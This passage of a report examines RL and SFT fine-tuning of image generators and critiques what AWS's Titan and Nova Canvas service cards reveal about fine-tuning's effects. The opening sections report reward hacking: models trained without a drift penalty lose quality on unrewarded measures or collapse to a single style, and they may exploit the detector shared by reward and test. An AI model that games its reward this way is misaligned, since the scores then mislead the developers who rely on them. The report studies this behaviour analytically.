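| Before RL | 0.63 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| RL without drift penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| RL with drift penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |

Both trained models reach 0.95 on GenEval, but without the penalty, the model's pictures are much worse by the other measures. With the penalty, attractiveness falls slightly, technical quality hardly changes and ImageReward rises.

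Without the penalty, a model trained on PickScore kept its high quality scores, perhaps because PickScore and the other scores measure similar things. But it produced pictures in only one style, and they were nearly identical even when the starting noise differed. The penalty prevented this loss of variety too.

With the drift penalty, training takes longer to reach the same reward. According to Liu and colleagues, stopping an unpenalised run early is not equivalent to using the penalty, though even with it, reward hacking remained on some prompts.

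The GenEval score of 0.95 may also overstate the model's improvement because the reward and the test used the same object detector, so the model could have learned to draw objects that this detector recognises easily. Results on other tasks suggest that much of the improvement is real. On T2I-CompBench++, which covers different objects and relationships, the score for the relative position of objects rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while the score for texture fell slightly. The model had trained on groups of two to four objects, but its success rate with groups of five or six also rose, from 13 to 48 per cent.

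Combining several rewards makes it harder for a model to raise its total score by sacrificing one goal. Zheng and colleagues trained a model on five rewards and compared it with Liu and colleagues' models, each trained on one reward.

| Reward used in training | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | Predicted attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 5.36 |
| GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 5.32 |
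| Text accuracy | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 5.32 |
| PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 5.90 |
| Five rewards together | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 6.01 |

The model trained on PickScore alone got worse at GenEval's simple prompts while its preference score rose. The model trained on five rewards improved on every measure in the table, including predicted attractiveness, which wasn't one of the five. But it was also trained with a different method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining rewards. And if several preference models give higher scores to the same attractive faces, adding more such models won't correct that bias.

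Swift-Image's developers found that training one model toward conflicting goals tends to improve it on some tasks and make it worse on others. So they used RL to train separate copies for generating images and for different kinds of editing, each with rewards suited to its task. They then had a single model generate images for each task and trained it on those images to match the predictions of that task's copy.

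## Do a developer's published results show that fine-tuning met its goals?

AWS explains the purpose of SFT and reports test results in its service cards for Titan Image Generator and Nova Canvas. In the reported results, Nova Canvas refused more harmful requests than Titan and drew men and women more evenly across occupations. But the published results don't show what SFT contributed, because they all describe a finished model or a whole service and none compares a model just before and just after SFT.

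### Amazon's results, goal by goal

The Titan figures below come from AWS's card for the second version of the model, and the Nova Canvas figures come from the card AWS updated in July 2025.

| Goal | Test | Titan, version 2 | Nova Canvas | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmful requests | Private sets of harmful prompts | 90% blocked | 98.8% blocked | Filters, or the whole service |
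| Avoid toxic content | Private sets of 2,000 prompts (Titan) and 3,000 (Nova Canvas) | 96.7% accuracy, 78.9% recall | 98.1%, no recall given | The whole service |
| Accept harmless requests | Text from COCO, a public set of captioned photographs | 91.6% passed | 98.1% passed | Mistaken refusals |
| Accept harmless requests | Private set of common nouns and short phrases | 91.5% passed | 98.1% passed | Mistaken refusals |
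| Draw any kind of person on request | Prompts that combine age, gender and skin colour | 8% blocked, 92% effective | Not reported | Filters and generator together |
| Combat bias | Biased material from red-teaming | Not reported | 97.3% blocked | How well the service catches bias |
| Draw diverse people by default | Prompts for retail pictures | 52% female, 48% male | 52% female, 48% male | Average mix of faces |
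| Draw diverse people by default | Prompts for 14 occupations | Gap under 5% for nine; housekeepers 99% female | Gap under 5% for all 14 | Mix of faces in each occupation |
| Match the prompt | Automated scores | On COCO captions, CLIPScore 79.13 and ImageReward 1.14 | TIFA 0.897, ImageReward 1.250 | Prompt following and, for ImageReward, predicted preference |

AWS publishes no figures for some of its goals. It trained both models to favour typical objects, such as hands with five fingers, but neither card gives the share of malformed hands. AWS says it evaluates Titan for distortions, but it reports only general scores. It also designed both models not to imitate existing works, but gives no rate of copying for either.

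### What a blocking rate measures

Nova Canvas filtered prompts before they reached the generator. A prompt filter that caught 98.8 per cent of the harmful prompts would produce AWS's figure even if SFT had not made the generator any safer. AWS doesn't report how many requests the prompt filters stopped and how many the image filters stopped.

A blocking rate can even count a success of fine-tuning as a failure. About 36 of the roughly 3,000 test prompts, or 1.2 per cent, got through. One of them might have asked for a naked pop star, and the generator might have drawn a clothed one, as a developer would want after SFT. The prompt would still count as a failure because the service didn't block it. The card doesn't describe the images that these prompts produced.

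The closest thing to a before-and-after figure is the share of harmless prompts that passed in Titan's first and second versions. It rose from 86.5 to 91.6 per cent on COCO captions and from 76.7 to 91.5 per cent on nouns and short phrases. AWS credits extra training data, but that data probably went into training the filters rather than the image model, since a diffusion model doesn't refuse prompts. The two versions may also differ in other ways.

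Nova Canvas's 98.1 per cent isn't directly comparable with these figures because AWS tested Titan on 100,000 prompts from COCO captions and Nova Canvas on COCO fragments of one to three words. The fragments aren't necessarily easier, since Titan's first version refused more short phrases than full captions.

The toxicity results need the most careful reading. AWS writes that Titan's safeguards "accurately block 96.7% of toxic content" with 78.9 per cent recall. AWS defines recall as the share of toxic prompts blocked, whereas accuracy also counts harmless prompts that the service lets through. Titan therefore missed about 21 per cent of the toxic prompts. Both figures can be right only if no more than about 16 per cent of the test prompts were toxic, and on such a test a filter that blocked nothing would still be at least 84 per cent accurate. For Nova Canvas, AWS gives 98.1 per cent and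 repeats the two definitions, but leaves out the recall. If the 98.1 per cent is also accuracy, Nova Canvas could have missed much more than 2 per cent of the toxic prompts.

### Who the models draw

The gender figures are better evidence about the generator, because a prompt for a judge shouldn't trigger a filter, and a filter can't change the gender of the person in an image. Nova Canvas's results for the 14 occupations are much better than Titan's. But Nova Canvas is a different model, so the improvement could come from its pre-training data or from SFT, and readers can't tell which from the card.

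Titan's failure is easier to interpret than Nova Canvas's success. AWS had fine-tuned Titan toward its design goals, but 99 per cent of the finished model's pictures of housekeepers still showed women. Whatever SFT contributed, it didn't produce the diverse results AWS wanted for that prompt.

Nova Canvas's result also depends on how many pictures AWS generated, which the card doesn't give. If "disparity" means the gap between the female and male shares, a perfectly balanced model tested with 1,000 pictures per occupation would, by chance, show a gap of 5 points or more in at least one of the 14 occupations about five times in six. With 4,000 pictures per occupation, all 14 gaps would stay below 5 points about 98 per cent of the time. So either AWS generated thousands of pictures for each occupation, or it measured disparity in a way that gives smaller figures, or it was lucky.

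Both cards report the same 52/48 split in identical wording. AWS may have copied the sentence from the older card without repeating the test, although two models could produce the same split. If AWS had sampled 1,000 faces from each model, and both had a true rate of 52 per cent, the results would round to the same whole number less than one time in five. The split is also a weak test of diversity, since Titan achieved it on retail pictures while its pictures of housekeepers showed almost only women.

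AWS reports that Nova Canvas "blocks 97.3% of observed bias in generations". This measures how well the service catches biased material that red-teamers had already found. Two generators could both score 97.3% even if one produced biased pictures ten times as often as the other. The test might also miss a model that drew every chief executive as a man.

Titan's test of drawing people on request is the more relevant one for a generator, and it uses AWS's own standard of an "effective" result. The reported 92 per cent can be read in two ways. If it covers all prompts, then every prompt that passed the filters produced an effective image. If it covers only the prompts that passed, then about 85 per cent of all prompts did. The second reading seems more likely, because success on every prompt that passed the filters would have been remarkable for any image generator in 2024.

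### The automated scores

For Nova Canvas, AWS incorrectly writes that ImageReward, like TIFA, breaks the prompt into detailed questions. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model that combines features of the prompt and the image and outputs a single number. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained it on people's rankings of four to nine images per prompt. AWS had correctly described ImageReward in the Titan card as a model built from human rankings.

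AWS also gives ImageReward a range of −2 to 2, but the training loss that Xu and colleagues use sets no upper or lower limit on scores. The loss depends only on the difference between two images' scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. A score of 1.250 therefore means little without another model's score on the same prompts.

Nova Canvas scored 1.250, but AWS doesn't name the prompts it used. The nearest comparison is Titan's score of 1.14 on COCO captions. The choice of prompts can change a model's score by more than the 0.11 between these two. In tests by Xu and colleagues, DALL-E 2 averaged 0.21 on real users' prompts and 0.54 on COCO captions, though the images for the COCO captions were also smaller. Even if AWS used the same prompts for both models, a lead of 0.11 would correspond to people preferring Nova Canvas's image only about 53 per cent of the time.

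ImageReward is still a reasonable score to publish. On 6,399 comparisons between images, it predicted people's choice 65.1 per cent of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed. Its average scores also ranked six early generators in the same order as people did, while Fréchet distance was almost unrelated to the human ranking. A developer could have used ImageReward to compare Nova Canvas before and after SFT.

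Titan's scores show why one number isn't enough to judge a model. AWS tested Titan on COCO captions and on DrawBench, a set of prompts with complex or conflicting details.

| Score | COCO captions | DrawBench |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 79.13 | 80.67 |
| ImageReward | 1.14 | 1.03 |
| Predicted attractiveness | 5.54 | 5.53 |
| Human Preference Score | 0.32 | Number missing |

Titan scored slightly higher on the harder prompts by CLIPScore but slightly lower by ImageReward. AWS says only that the missing score is higher than those of other models. CLIPScores from different developers aren't always directly comparable. Titan's 79.13 and the score of about 34 for Apple's DiT-Air seem to use different scales. Titan's score probably corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.32, which would put it slightly below DiT-Air.

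Nova Canvas's TIFA score of 0.897 comes from 4,000 public prompts, which makes it the best documented quality figure in either card. AWS uses it under both "veracity" and "robustness". About one answer in ten was wrong, but the average doesn't show how the errors were spread across images. With 12 questions per image, the same score could mean that most images had one mistake or that about a tenth of them were completely wrong.

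AWS acknowledges in both cards that automated testing "does not always correlate well with human assessment" when people know what a picture is for. A fashion designer may care about the fabric, while an advertiser cares more about a realistic face. AWS calls human judgement critical for harder tasks and says it carries out human evaluations, but all the quality scores in the two cards are automated.

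### Retirement and a newer test

Outsiders can no longer check these figures against the products. AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives 30 June 2026 as the end-of-life date for Titan's second version, and its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that Nova Canvas reached end of life on 30 September. Requests to Nova Canvas now fail unless the customer has a private arrangement. While it was still running, evidence of its performance could be hard to find, because AWS's model page directed readers looking for that information to the card for three other models, Nova Micro, Lite and Pro.

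AWS doesn't seem to have published a newer service card for an image generator. A December 2025 card covers Nova 2 Lite, which AWS says accepts images but produces only text. That month AWS also announced Nova 2 Omni, which can generate and edit images (*Introducing Amazon Nova 2 Omni in Preview*, 2025).

Omni may not have a long future either. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has stopped prioritising Omni and other models in favour of one new frontier model. Amazon had set no end date for Omni by late July, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life*. The model Amazon launched that December, Ergo, is for writing code and similar tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026).

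Amazon tested Omni's pictures much more openly than those of its predecessors. In its technical report on the Nova 2 models, Amazon describes a side-by-side test with 1,000 prompts, which it published. An outside company ran the test, raters didn't know which model had made which images, and the order varied. Raters judged both prompt following and looks. With ties counted as half a win, Omni's win rates were:

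| Opponent | Omni's win rate |
|---|---|
| Nova Canvas | 85.8% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [pro] | 63.3% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [max] | 59.8% |
| GPT Image 1 | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 39.2% |

Amazon excluded any prompt that triggered either model's filters. This brings the test closer to comparing the generators alone, though the report doesn't include the number of prompts removed. Omni's largest lead over Nova Canvas, 94.8 per cent, was on pictures with text, and AWS had warned customers not to expect these from Nova Canvas.

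The results are credible partly because they include two losses. But the table combines the two criteria into one win rate, so readers can't tell how much of Omni's lead came from looks and how much from prompt following. Omni is also a new kind of model that handles text, audio and video in addition to images, so its lead over Nova Canvas reflects about a year of other changes as well as any fine-tuning.

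### How other developers compare

Microsoft and Google DeepMind also state goals for their image models and test finished products. Their model cards leave the same gap as Amazon's.

| Developer and model | Stated goal | Test | Does the test isolate SFT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Nova Canvas | Safety, fairness, prompt following and others | Blocking rates, gender shares, automated scores | No |
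| Microsoft, MAI-Image-2.6 | Fewer harmful images; appealing pictures that match the prompt | People compare its pictures with rivals' | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Less harmful content; precise edits and clear text | Comparison with two earlier models on popular tasks | No |
| Apple, DiT-Air | Better pictures and prompt following | The same scores before and after SFT | Yes, for the whole stage |

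Microsoft doesn't mention fine-tuning in its card, so there is no claim about SFT to check. Google DeepMind mentions SFT only as one of several measures against risk, so a low rate of harmful images from the finished product would reflect the combined effect of all of them.

Apple's DiT-Air report and Meta's Emu paper isolate the effect of the SFT stage, but not of the choice of pictures. Both are research papers for readers who want to know which methods work, whereas developers write product cards for a different audience.

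### The case for testing the whole service

AWS can reasonably reply that customers don't need to know what SFT did. AWS describes its cards as a source of information for customers. They could buy only the whole service, so a test with the filters off would describe a product that nobody could use. A publisher choosing an image generator for a children's book wants to know how often a harmful picture will reach its staff, and it doesn't matter to the publisher whether a filter or the generator's weights prevented the others.

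AWS also presents its figures as examples "to illustrate our methodology" and tells customers to test the service on their own material. It says that it used SFT "to increase" alignment with its goals, which describes the purpose of SFT, but it does not offer a number in either card as proof that SFT succeeded.

This defence is strongest for the blocking rates. It is weaker when a customer fine-tunes the model, which both products allowed, because further training can weaken a default such as an even gender balance. The customer would want to know whether that balance depended on weights that its own training would change. Regulators and researchers may also want to know whether the model would still behave safely if someone ran it without its filters.

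Developers may also worry about revealing trade secrets or publishing embarrassing pictures from an unfinished model. The worry about trade secrets applies to the training images and settings, but an outsider can judge the results without seeing either. The potential embarrassment is a real drawback of publishing, especially for safety tests.

### The smallest useful disclosure

For a goal such as gender balance, a developer could publish:

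- the target, chosen before the test
- the prompts
- every image that the last checkpoint before SFT and the first one after it produced for those prompts, with the filters off and the same seeds and settings

For AWS's 14 occupations, 100 images per prompt from each checkpoint would total 2,800. That is too few to confirm a gap under 5 per cent, but more than enough to show a change from 99 per cent women to near half. Outsiders could count the faces themselves and look for side effects the developer hadn't thought to measure, such as fewer old people. Amazon has already published the prompts for its Omni test, so it would mainly have to add the images.

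Publishing the images wouldn't be appropriate for a test of violent or sexual content. The developer could instead give an independent evaluator access to both checkpoints and publish the number of harmful images from each. The evaluator could also confirm that the images came from the right checkpoints and that the developer hadn't picked the best ones. Otherwise, outsiders would have to trust the developer on both points. To claim that its choice of training images caused the difference, the developer would need to add a third set of images, from a copy of the model fine-tuned on ordinary images.
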